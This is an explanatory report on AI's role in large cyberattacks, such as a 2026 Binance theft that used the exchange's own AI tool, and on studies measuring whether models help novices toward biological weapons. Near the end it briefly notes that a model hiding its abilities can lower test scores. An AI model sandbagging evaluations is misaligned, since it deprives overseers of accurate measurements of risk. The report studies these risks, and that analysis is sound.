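On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in what may be the largest theft of money on record. The next day, before Binance had published its findings, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported a commentator's claim that the theft signalled a wave of AI hacking. According to the findings, which Binance published on November 3, the hackers worked patiently and relied mostly on deceiving employees.

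According to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), an employee on Binance's wallet team downloaded a programming tool in June that the hackers had tampered with. The team develops the wallets that hold and transfer Binance's cryptocurrency. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but by then the hackers had learned who worked on the team.

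In September another engineer, who was looking for a new job, interviewed with a fake company. The engineer met its supposed chief executive by video and downloaded malicious code as part of the process. On October 20 the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the computers of two wallet developers. Nine days later the hackers used one developer's computer and the other's credentials to start the theft.

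The hackers took 233 million units of the currency XRP from five wallets in four minutes, then took bitcoin and other currencies. An internal alert warned Binance about the large transfers, but suspending withdrawals did not stop all of them. Staff had to devise new procedures to cancel the permissions that the hackers had given themselves. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first.

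Binance's response led to the freezing of about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, which left the thieves with roughly $3.5 billion. The exchange closed for several days and used its reserves to replace customers' coins. By November 3 it had replenished 98% of the affected assets, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026).

The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean state hacking group, for the theft, and North Korea has denied it. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that the thieves or their associates moved the money through about 12,000 wallets, switching to a new one every 25 seconds. Software has carried out repetitive transactions quickly for decades, and Tom Robinson, co-founder of the tracing firm Elliptic, thought this was ordinary automation under human supervision, not an AI agent.

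Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was the victim's own AI. Of the other steps, which included a fake recruiter, a malicious file and reused credentials, he said, "None of it required a model." He added that companies have spent years asking what attackers can do with AI, but little time asking what attackers can do with a company's own AI.

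Segal's argument about what the theft required is persuasive, but it doesn't rule out that the hackers used AI of their own, for instance to write code or build the fake company. Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, said the hackers destroyed their tools and traces as they went, so investigators may never find out. Public accounts also give little detail about what the internal tool did on October 20. The hackers would probably have succeeded without it if it only saved them some searching, but it may have been essential if it had access to machines they couldn't otherwise reach.

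The case also exposed a problem with reporting inside companies. An employee who suspects that a job interview was a trap can't report it without admitting to having looked for another job. Segal had no evidence that this kept anyone at Binance from reporting, but he recommends that employers promise in advance not to punish such an admission. Aviation's confidential reporting system offers pilots similar protection.

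### Billion-dollar attacks without AI

Attackers could cause losses on this scale well before capable AI models existed. According to the US and British governments, Russian military intelligence hid destructive software in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program in June 2017. The software, known as NotPetya, spread by itself between computers and scrambled their contents beyond recovery. It soon reached companies far outside Ukraine, including the shipping company Maersk, which had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Wired, 2018) cites a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in total damage.

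| Attack | Known or estimated loss | Known role of AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Over $10 billion | None | Greenberg |
| Theft from the exchange Bybit, 2025 | $1.4 billion | None reported | Greig |
| Data extortion, 2025 | No total published; demands of $75,000 to over $500,000 each | Most of the operation | Anthropic, The Japan Times |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | No public estimate | 80–90% of the work | SecureWorld |
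| Theft from Binance, 2026 | $6.3 billion stolen, $2.85 billion of it frozen | Victim's own tool, in one step | AsiaOne |

If all 17 victims of the extortion campaign had paid $500,000, the attacker would have collected $8.5 million, less than 1% of the $1 billion threshold in the California and New York definitions. Some demands were higher, and investigation and repair would have added to the victims' losses, but total losses would almost certainly still have been far below $1 billion.

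In these cases, the size of the loss depended mainly on which targets the attackers reached. The NotPetya attackers controlled an update that thousands of companies installed automatically, and the Binance hackers gained control of wallets holding billions of dollars. In the expected-harm calculation, a model raises the harm per successful attack only if it helps attackers reach targets like these. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, especially since AI use usually becomes known only when a developer detects it.

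Average losses from malicious software can mislead. Most of it causes modest losses, but a program that spreads by itself, as NotPetya did, can go far beyond the attackers' intended target. An AI-assisted attack could do the same without being more sophisticated than those the NCSC described in November.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Attackers and system owners can use the same model to find weaknesses, so the effect of better models depends on who uses them first and who can act on the results. A defender has to protect every system because an attacker needs only one way in. AI makes this imbalance matter more because a model can check all of those systems for weaknesses.

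As a hypothetical example, suppose a company has 200 systems connected to the internet, each with a 1% chance of having an exploitable weakness. A human attacker with time to examine 20 of them would find at least one weakness about 18% of the time, while an AI agent that examines all 200 would find one about 87% of the time. Familiar attacks can therefore become much more dangerous without any new technique. But if the company runs the same agent first and fixes nine in ten weaknesses, the chance that the attacker's agent finds one falls to about 18%.

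The example assumes that the company acts on what it finds, but companies are often slow to do so. In March 2017 Microsoft published a fix for the flaw that NotPetya later used to spread. In May, before NotPetya, another self-spreading program called WannaCry used the same flaw to disrupt about a third of NHS trusts in England. Britain's National Audit Office concluded that basic security practice could have prevented the WannaCry attack. The NCSC's statement that good practice would stop nearly all of the AI-assisted attacks is therefore only partly reassuring, since organisations were failing to follow the same advice long before AI agents made weaknesses easier to find.

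Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* argues that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers, partly because mistakes are worse for defenders. If an attacker's agent crashes a server, the attacker can usually move on to another target, but a defender's agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's records system causes the disruption it was supposed to prevent.

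Defenders have advantages too. Besides early access to some models, they can legally examine their own source code, and a properly fixed flaw stays fixed. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of an operating system used on much of the internet, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, cited that figure as evidence that AI is speeding up repair. Patching reached a record over the summer, but attacks had not risen to match by September, which also fits the view that defenders benefited first.

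However, fixes from software makers do little about many of the weaknesses behind the autumn attacks. The FBI observed that intruders using AI typically chain several minor configuration errors to gain administrative control. The NCSC mentioned forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Microsoft and the Linux project can't correct these mistakes, because each organisation made its own. Organisations with few security staff are the least likely to find them, so defensive AI could make software much safer and still leave a small council or clinic exposed.

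A surge of fixes also creates work for everyone who has to install them. The NCSC warned of a "patch wave" because skilled people using AI would find flaws faster than before, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. After GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, the agency advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install urgent fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. For a small organisation, taking an unneeded system off the internet is easier than installing urgent fixes within hours, since a system that nobody can reach needs no emergency patch.

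According to FutureScot, the NCSC's longer-term plan is for defenders to use agents too, some to search for weaknesses and others to contain intruders. For now, the FBI recommends the more limited step of letting software automatically cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected machines, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards. A false alarm would temporarily lock some employees out, but waiting for a person to approve each action could give an AI-driven intruder hours inside the network.

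## Experiments on whether AI helps people make biological weapons

Evaluators can test whether a model can take over a simulated company network, but nobody can ethically run the equivalent test for a biological weapon. Researchers instead study harmless substitutes for parts of the work. They give models written tests of laboratory knowledge, ask people to write plans with and without a model's help, and watch novices attempt tasks in a real laboratory. AI developers also run their own trials, mostly written exercises, before they release a model. Laboratory studies come closest to what an attacker would have to do, but they are slow and expensive, so most of the evidence comes from written tests.

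### Knowledge tests

In a review for Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the biological tests of eight AI companies. They considered the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) the most informative of the three public tests that companies used most. SecureBio, a research organisation that studies biological risks, released the VCT in 2025. Its questions describe problems in virology experiments, often with an image, and ask how to solve them. SecureBio aimed for practical questions that a web search would not answer, and left out explicitly hazardous material.

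For comparison, expert virologists answered questions from their own specialisms with the internet to help them. They averaged 22.1%.

That score looks low partly because test-takers have to pick out every correct option in a question, and one mistake loses the whole mark. Suppose, for illustration, that each question had five statements to judge. Someone who judged each statement correctly 74% of the time would get about 22% of the questions entirely right, while someone who did so just over 90% of the time would get about 61%. A large difference in test scores can therefore come from a smaller difference in knowledge.

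The best current models score about 61%. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives that score for GPT-6.2 Astra, three points above GPT-6 Astra and roughly level with Claude Opus 5.5. The model scored about the same on a revised version of the test that makes answers harder to guess from the wording, so such guessing probably doesn't explain the result. SecureBio ran the model with its biological filters off and left out any questions it refused. The score therefore measures the knowledge in the model, including some that an ordinary user can't get from it.

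Open-weight models score close to the leading models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, compares 13 models on the VCT. Reflection's Beam and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro tied for third place with 52%, more than double the experts' score. On the related Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, all 13 models beat the experts' 31%, and only one percentage point separated the top five. Scores this close give little indication of which of the top models is the most dangerous.

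Saturation, where most models score close to the maximum, is the more extreme version of this problem. Ho and Berg found in June 2025 that nearly all the public biology tests were saturated, with the VCT as the main exception. They also doubted that some of the older tests measured anything useful to an attacker. One of these tests asks the model to find errors that the evaluators inserted into published laboratory instructions, but an attacker could read the correct version.

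A low score on a good test is fairly reassuring, because a model that can't answer the questions probably can't coach someone through the work. A high score is harder to interpret because, as *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes the usual objection, the test may measure only how well a model repeats information that anyone could have looked up. The VCT partly answers this objection, since the experts could search the web and still did much worse than the models. But the experts already know how to work in a laboratory, while a novice may not know which questions to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

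*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested whether novices could get correct answers from models, and found the 4.16-fold gain in accuracy over the internet alone. The study had 57 participants. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy took the written and multiple-choice tests, including the VCT, over two months. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and most completed one long computer-based task. None of the participants did laboratory work, and the written-test results depend on only ten people, although each took several tests. Even so, the study makes it harder to argue that only experts can use the information a model can provide.

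### Plan-writing studies in 2024

Besides answering questions, someone planning an attack has to choose a goal, find out what it requires and notice what could go wrong. Two studies published in early 2024 tested whether AI models helped with such planning, and people still cite them as evidence that the danger is exaggerated.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an experiment at RAND, an American research institute, in which fifteen teams of three played attackers planning a biological attack. Some teams had a language model and the internet, while others had only the internet. Experts judged how viable the plans were, and those from teams with a model were not significantly more viable. RAND concluded that the models of the time had not measurably changed the risk.

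*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published experiments, reports a p-value of 0.64 for this one. If models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. The experiment therefore gave no reason to think that models helped, but it was too small to show that they didn't. If the 15 teams were split evenly between the two conditions, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect about 1.6 times the ordinary spread in scores between teams, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller, so it could have missed a model that reliably turned an average team into a good one.

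RAND acknowledged that its results were sensitive to who was on each team, a related weakness that *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability* highlights. With so few teams, one especially capable person could change the average for a whole condition.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. OpenAI randomly assigned them to use either GPT-4 and the internet or the internet alone, and graders scored the accuracy of their written answers out of 10. Access to GPT-4 raised the average score by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and too small to be conclusive. The larger gain among experts could easily be chance, but it fits the idea that people who already know a subject get more out of a model.

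Both studies had strong comparison groups. A written plan consists largely of published information, so people with a search engine and plenty of time can do much of the work without a model. The models were also much weaker than today's. GPT-4 came out in 2023, before models could check their own reasoning at length or work through long tasks.

Soon after the studies appeared, Walsh (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that neither was conclusive and that they were mainly useful for showing how to design better ones. That judgement has held up. The studies are reasonable evidence that the chatbots of 2023 did not transform attack planning, but they provide almost no evidence about the models of late 2026.

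### Developers' own trials

Many developers have promised to add protections once a model can give serious help with weapons, which gives them a reason to run trials. They publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic ran an early trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts in 2024 and found no significant uplift.

Its 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 had a different result. Participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders scored the plans. People with only the internet scored 25%. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports that people using Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high, or about 63%, and people using Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, scored 1.70 times as high, or about 43%.

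Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 5 would indicate a significant additional risk. *AI and biological risk* concludes from the result that the model gave novices meaningful help but stayed below this threshold. Ho and Berg noticed that no model could have reached 5 if scores stop at 100%, because the highest possible ratio over a 25% baseline is 4. Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the threshold was a mistake.

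The ratio also depends heavily on the comparison group's score. If people with only the internet had scored 12% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have given a ratio of about 5.3 and crossed the threshold, with no change in the model. If the maximum score was 100%, Opus 4 closed about half of the gap between the internet group's score and a perfect score.

Anthropic considered more than the threshold. It released Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not clearly rule out that the model was dangerous. Ho and Berg considered this largely justified, though they did not think the tests gave strong evidence that amateurs could now make weapons.

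Developers have since become more willing to say that their models could help with known weapons. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol "High" for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Anthropic treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training. These ratings are decisions about how cautious to be, based on many kinds of evidence. Neither company has shown in a laboratory that its models enable novices to make a weapon.

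Anthropic ran two more trials with people for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. But its recent assessments focus on whether a model could replace the rare specialists that a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind of weapon. In September 2026 Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace them.

An outside critique, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with that conclusion but finds the evidence thin. The judgement depended mostly on the opinions of experts who had worked with the model, possibly fewer than ten of them. In one automated task, people had two to three hours, while the model was limited to a million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The review estimates that those tokens cost about $50 and that the human participants had 2 to 10 times as many resources. The model might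 have scored higher with more tokens.

OpenAI has also begun to test whether models can do research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which a model predicts the outcomes of 21 experiments that seven academics had not yet published. The model can't have read the answers during training, which avoids a common weakness of knowledge tests. Another test measures how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can complete alone, using harmless organisms. Neither test measures uplift, because no person works with the model. They are most relevant to whether a model could do work for which an attacker would otherwise need a trained colleague.

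Reflection ran a small planning trial for Beam, with no laboratory work, and found no statistically significant effect. Published trials across the industry mostly compare what people write.

### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

A person with perfect instructions can still fail in a laboratory, because much of the work depends on practised manual skill and on recognising when something looks wrong. Until 2026, the public experiments on whether AI helps with this work were very small. Anthropic ran one with eight people and saw no evidence that AI helped. In another, with five people in each group, the group with AI did somewhat better, but with so few participants the difference could easily have been luck.

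*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large trial. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. About four in five were undergraduates. Half came from biological subjects, which means many were new to laboratory work but not to biology.

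Active Site randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group of 77 was allowed to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked, including the AI summaries in search engines. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models. Each person then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together represented the work of making a virus. The materials were harmless, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

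Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to find a method, choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant items, and learn to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked. Active Site switched off the models' safety filters, so refusals were not a major obstacle.

The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the group with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

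The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, so people with models did slightly worse in the trial. But if one more person had succeeded with a model and one fewer without, the ratio would have been 1.23. The 95% confidence interval, a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore can't rule out that models cut the success rate by three quarters, or that they multiplied it by more than two and a half.

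Active Site had expected far more successes. It planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish, or about 14 and 31 people. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% for the internet group and 27% for the model group, or about 9 and 21 people. A trial of this size would probably have detected a difference as large as the one Active Site assumed.

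With so few successes, the trial was likely to miss any smaller effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant 9 or 10 people in the model group finishing instead of 5. Even if the models had tripled the odds, so that about 13 people finished, the trial would have missed the effect about a quarter of the time. A standard calculation suggests that Active Site would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of people finishing from 6.6% to 13.2%.

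In the expected-harm calculation, doubling the chance of success doubles expected deaths. The best laboratory experiment so far would probably not have detected a doubling in the chance of success.

Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks. They estimated that a novice with a model was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true effect was positive. People with models also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they did not finish. The researchers chose this combined analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. It suggests that the benefit is modest and is evidence against an enormous one.

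Participants' opinions were consistent with these results. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. During the study, participants with access to models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without access became more convinced that a model would have helped.

Participants in the trial mostly used older models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available only in the trial's last few weeks, and none of the leading models of December 2026 existed yet. The result therefore doesn't set an upper limit on how much current models could help a novice, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate.

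A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, compared the participants' conversations with the models to their laboratory notebooks. It found that the model group did no better partly because the models often gave wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, which is a more specific reason to expect better results from newer models.

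Some novices in the trial failed because the written advice they got was wrong, which weakens the popular interpretation that they failed because no text can teach laboratory skill. But the new analysis does not show that they would have succeeded with correct advice, since they might have made another error later. Nobody has yet published a trial of similar size with the newer models.

### Smaller effects in more realistic tasks

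Three of these experiments used models from roughly the same period in 2025, so readers can compare the tasks without comparing very different generations of AI.

| Study | What participants did | What the researchers measured | Result with models divided by result without |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Written and computer-based tests | Accuracy | 4.16 |
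| Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 | Wrote a plan | Graded score | 2.53 |
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory work | Completion of three core tasks | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The measured uplift falls as the task becomes more realistic, which would be expected if models mainly supply knowledge and the work requires more than that. But the table supports this explanation less than it seems to, because the three studies had different participants and measured different things. For example, a mostly correct plan receives most of the marks, while completing two of three laboratory tasks counts as a failure. The range for the laboratory trial also just includes Anthropic's result of 2.53, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other.

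It is safest not to treat a score on a written test as a direct measure of the risk of attack. When a company reports that its model outscores virologists on the VCT, the laboratory trial is a reason to ask how much of that knowledge a novice could put into practice.

### Objections to the evidence

Some critics of biological testing think the tests exaggerate the danger, while others worry that a reassuring result will lead people to ignore a real danger.

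*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) takes the first position. It calls for precise accounts of how a model would lead to physical harm, and for experiments with clear controls and realistic conditions. It opposes making companies run tests that lack a sound theory or method. Active Site's trial meets several of these demands, with random assignment, a blocked comparison group and a preregistered plan. But it left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, because participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or avoid attention.

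Paid volunteers also differ from attackers in ways that make the results look too reassuring. They worked four hours a day, could not study at home, and had only eight weeks. A determined group could spend years on the problem, try again after each failure, and include someone with scientific training. A trial with students doesn't show how much a model would help trained people, who are some critics' main concern.

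Another difficulty is deciding which tools the comparison group can use. Blocking AI for that group clearly shows what models add to the internet, which a government needs to know when deciding how worried to be about AI in general. It doesn't show what a new closed model adds for someone who already has DeepSeek V4 Pro on a private computer, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to release the model. If both groups do very well, the model has added little, but the world may still be in danger because the task has become easy for everyone.

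Secrecy makes many developers' results hard to judge. In 2025 Ho and Berg could not find out how Anthropic graded its planning trial or where its thresholds came from. They found no published biological evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Companies have a good reason to withhold questions and answers that might help an attacker, but that reason doesn't apply to the range of a score. Companies also benefit commercially from finding that a model is safe, so outsiders have reason to want independent checks.

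Outside assessments of biological capabilities have improved for some models. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, about three weeks before release, and SecureBio published its own findings. By contrast, the review of Mythos 5.1 found no sign that Anthropic had asked outsiders to assess the model's biological capabilities, although it had asked them to assess other risks.

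SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends written and automated tests against critics who would accept only laboratory evidence. It concedes much of the criticism, including that memorised answers can inflate scores and that poor prompting or a model hiding its abilities can lower them. The link between test scores and real harm remains poorly understood.

The defence of these tests is mainly that they cost less and take less time than laboratory trials. A new test costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to run again on each new model. A laboratory trial large enough to be useful costs millions, and researchers might manage one a year, while developers release models far more often. Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time companies had replaced the models it tested.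 If governments waited for a good laboratory trial of each model before acting, they would always be acting on information about an older one.

SecureBio makes such tests and sells its expertise in them, so it has an interest in this argument, but the argument is sound within limits. It is strongest for tests that a model fails. A cheap test that clearly shows a model lacks some essential knowledge can save everyone the expense of a trial, provided the evaluators tried hard to elicit the model's best performance. The argument is much weaker now that leading models beat experts on nearly every test, because such failures are rarer.

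SecureBio proposes using occasional large trials to find out which cheap tests predict success in the laboratory. Vaccine researchers do something similar when they learn that a certain level of antibodies correlates with protection, and then measure antibodies instead of waiting for people to fall ill. For AI, researchers would record where novices failed because of a model's bad advice, build a test around those mistakes, and run it on every new model. The reanalysis of Active Site's trial is a first attempt at this. It identified mistakes that newer models avoid, but only another laboratory trial can establish whether avoiding them helps more novices succeed.

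## Why experts disagree about the risk of a mass-casualty biological attack

Experts disagree about how likely each condition for a mass-casualty biological attack is, and about how much an AI model changes it. A person or group must intend to kill many people, gain the necessary knowledge, obtain materials, and succeed in practice before anyone stops them. The pathogen must then spread. A novice who completed every task in Active Site's laboratory trial would still be a long way from causing an epidemic.

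### How doubts multiply

If the conditions for an attack are independent, the chance of an attack is the product of their probabilities. In a hypothetical case with five conditions, the chance of an attack is about 33% if each condition has an 80% chance of being met, and about 3% if each has a 50% chance. Experts who differ moderately about each condition can therefore differ tenfold about the chance of an attack.

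Righetti (2025), of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), applied this method in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* to an epidemic started deliberately by one person or a very small group. He estimated how many people have relevant training, what share could do the technical work, what share the authorities would stop, and what share would try in a given year. He also estimated the chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic and the number of deaths if it did. His central estimate was a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic each year, or about 2,000 expected deaths a year.

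Righetti's estimate rose to 1.0% a year, or 14,000 expected deaths, when he also considered a future AI system that enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus and helped people write workable attack plans. His 90% range for that probability was 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five forecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates were somewhat lower, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. No published experiment has shown that AI gives novices this much practical help.

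Multiplying the probabilities also limits how much help with one condition can matter. Suppose a group has a 50% chance of gaining the knowledge, 50% of obtaining materials, 10% of succeeding in practice and 20% of causing wide spread, which gives an overall chance of 0.5%. A perfect source of knowledge would at most double that to 1%. Raising the chance of practical success from 10% to 20% would also double the total, and raising it to 100% would increase the total tenfold. People who think the knowledge is already easy to get therefore expect a chatbot to add little, while people who think a chatbot can improve practical success expect it to add much more.

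Multiplying the average chances of meeting each condition underestimates the risk when a few capable groups are likely to meet all of them. Suppose 100 groups attempt a task with three steps. Ten are competent and have an 80% chance of completing each step, while the other 90 have a 5% chance. The average chance per step is 12.5%, which implies a 0.2% chance of completing all three. But the competent groups finish about half the time, so the actual success rate across all 100 groups is about 5%, or 26 times as high.

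AI could strengthen this kind of dependence, because one model may help the same person with knowledge, planning and practical problems. Other dependences lower the risk. The people with the most skill may be the least likely to want a massacre, and a long project gives neighbours, colleagues and the police more time to notice it.

### Whether text can teach practical skill

Laboratory work depends on habits that people usually learn by working beside someone experienced. According to Bengio and colleagues, some experts argue that complex procedures, equipment and regulated materials would still defeat most novices, however good their instructions. Others reply that models can now supply some of this practical knowledge. A user can show a model a photograph or video of a failed experiment and ask what went wrong, which a textbook doesn't allow.

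Active Site's trial partly supports both sides, since a few novices learned the skills from the internet alone but most failed even in a well-equipped laboratory.

Specialists underestimated how hard novices would find laboratory work. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that the median virologist expected 30% of the internet-only group and 40% of the group with AI models to succeed. The median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of accurate predictions, expected 8% and 16%. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. Only 17 virologists took part, so the difference between virologists and superforecasters is uncertain. One possible explanation is that experts forget how long it took them to learn what now seems simple, which would support the view that practical skill is a serious barrier.

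A chemist or biology graduate with laboratory experience may need help with only a few unfamiliar steps, and a group can recruit such a person. Bengio and colleagues describe an ongoing debate about whether AI mainly helps novices or makes people with existing expertise more efficient. The objection about practical skill is much weaker if AI mainly helps people who already have expertise.

### Whether the information is already public

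Another objection is that a chatbot only repeats what anyone can find in papers and textbooks. California's law partly reflects this objection by excluding risks from information available in a similar form elsewhere.

Public information can still be hard to use. A novice has to find the right sources, notice when they conflict, and work out which parts apply to the problem. Bengio and colleagues conclude that models let novices find relevant information and put it in context faster than internet searches do. The experiment in which novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet supports this, at least for written and computer-based work. The objection that the information is already public is stronger for laboratory work, where nobody has yet measured a clear advantage for models over the internet.

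Saving an attacker time matters even if they would eventually have found everything unaided, because someone who would give up after six discouraging months might continue if they made good progress in the first six weeks. How often this would happen depends on the psychology of would-be attackers, so researchers can't measure it in laboratory trials with paid volunteers.

### How many people want this

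Biological attacks have been very rare. Many violent groups have no use for an epidemic because it would kill their own supporters, and they could not control it or stop it in return for concessions. Guns and bombs are also easier to obtain and more predictable.

Two attacks show that the intention exists. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, wanted to kill on a large scale and had thousands of members, trained scientists and a lot of money. Its attempts to use biological weapons in the early 1990s caused no known deaths. In 1995 it released a chemical nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. In the United States, letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001 and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory had acted alone in sending them. He died before any trial, and a National Research Council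 review later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

Critics can point out that Aum Shinrikyo had far more resources than a lone amateur with a chatbot and still failed. People who are more worried can answer that Aum had intent and money but lacked the right expertise, which a good model might supply. If the FBI was right that one expert sent the 2001 anthrax letters, he achieved more with biology than a wealthy organisation did. Two cases aren't enough to settle how much difference advice would have made, and neither came close to 100,000 deaths.

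Even if very few people want to carry out a biological attack, the risk grows as more people become able to. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could currently make a suitable virus without the authorities stopping them, and that this number would rise to about 981,000 with the AI system he imagines. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten million capable people would try each year. There would be an attempt about every 112 years at the current number and about every ten years at the higher one, though most attempts might still fail.

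Nobody can measure that one-in-ten-million figure, and experts' past judgements about terrorism give little reason for confidence. Righetti cites a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. No mass-casualty biological attack followed, but that doesn't refute a forecast that also covered other weapons and smaller attacks, and such estimates are hard to check even afterwards.

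### Biological design models and DNA orders

Specialised biological design models learn from data such as protein and DNA sequences and produce designs for molecules or organisms, whereas chatbots give explanations and advice. A design is useful only to someone who can make and test it, and many designs fail, so these tools have mainly helped trained scientists. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used such a model to design a whole virus, although it infects bacteria and not people. Chatbots can now operate design tools for users who could not do so themselves, but it isn't clear how much this adds to the risk. A survey of 375 design tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

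A design on a computer can't infect anyone until someone turns it into physical material. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check each order for sequences linked to dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes synthesis as the key point for intercepting misuse. Screening works whichever AI model the customer used, including an open-weight model without safeguards, and even if they used none. But an attacker might not need to order DNA, and lists of known dangerous sequences may become outdated as AI produces new designs.

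Screening of synthetic DNA orders in the United States was largely voluntary until 2024, when the government made it a condition of federal research funding. On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced that framework with a stricter policy. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding will be allowed to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen orders, verify customers and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test whether the screening works, instead of relying on suppliers to vouch for themselves as the old framework did. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

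The policy does not cover laboratories, companies and individuals that use only private money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Many suppliers will probably screen every customer anyway, but they are not required to. Congress is considering bipartisan bills that could extend the requirement. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of a law (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026).

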